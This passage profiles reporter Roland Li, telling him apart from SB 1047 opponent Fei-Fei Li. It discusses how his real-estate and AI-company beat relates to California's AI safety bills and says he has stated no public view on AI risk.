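Someone searching for "Li" and "SB 1047" could confuse Roland Li with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was one of the bill's best-known opponents. She criticized it in a Fortune commentary in August 2024.

A reporter who covers AI companies doesn't necessarily cover AI safety. For the Sierra story, Li needed to know how big the office was, who owned the building and how close the parties were to signing. A reporter on SB 1047 had to understand how a developer might test a model for dangerous abilities, and which amendments would win over which legislators. The two kinds of story may involve the same companies, but they call for somewhat different skills, and a newspaper can reasonably split the work between two people.

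The bill came close to Li's beat when opponents warned that it would drive AI companies out of California. A reporter who knew the office market could have checked whether any of them were looking for space elsewhere. SB 53 later partly tested that warning. Within six months of its signing, Anthropic had leased two buildings on Howard Street and OpenAI had passed 1 million square feet in the city. But SB 53 asks much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, so this doesn't show that the companies would have stayed under SB 1047.

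Li doesn't appear to have stated a view on AI risk in his own name. His posts from 2025 don't contain one, and neither does the description of his interests on his website, where he calls himself "fascinated by the ever-changing interplay between technology, business and culture" and says he feels lucky to live in a time of "unprecedented disruption". He probably wrote that page around 2015, years before ChatGPT, because it presents his move from Brooklyn to Oakland as recent news. The rent post comes closest to a statement of his own about AI, but it is about AI's effect on apartment hunters.
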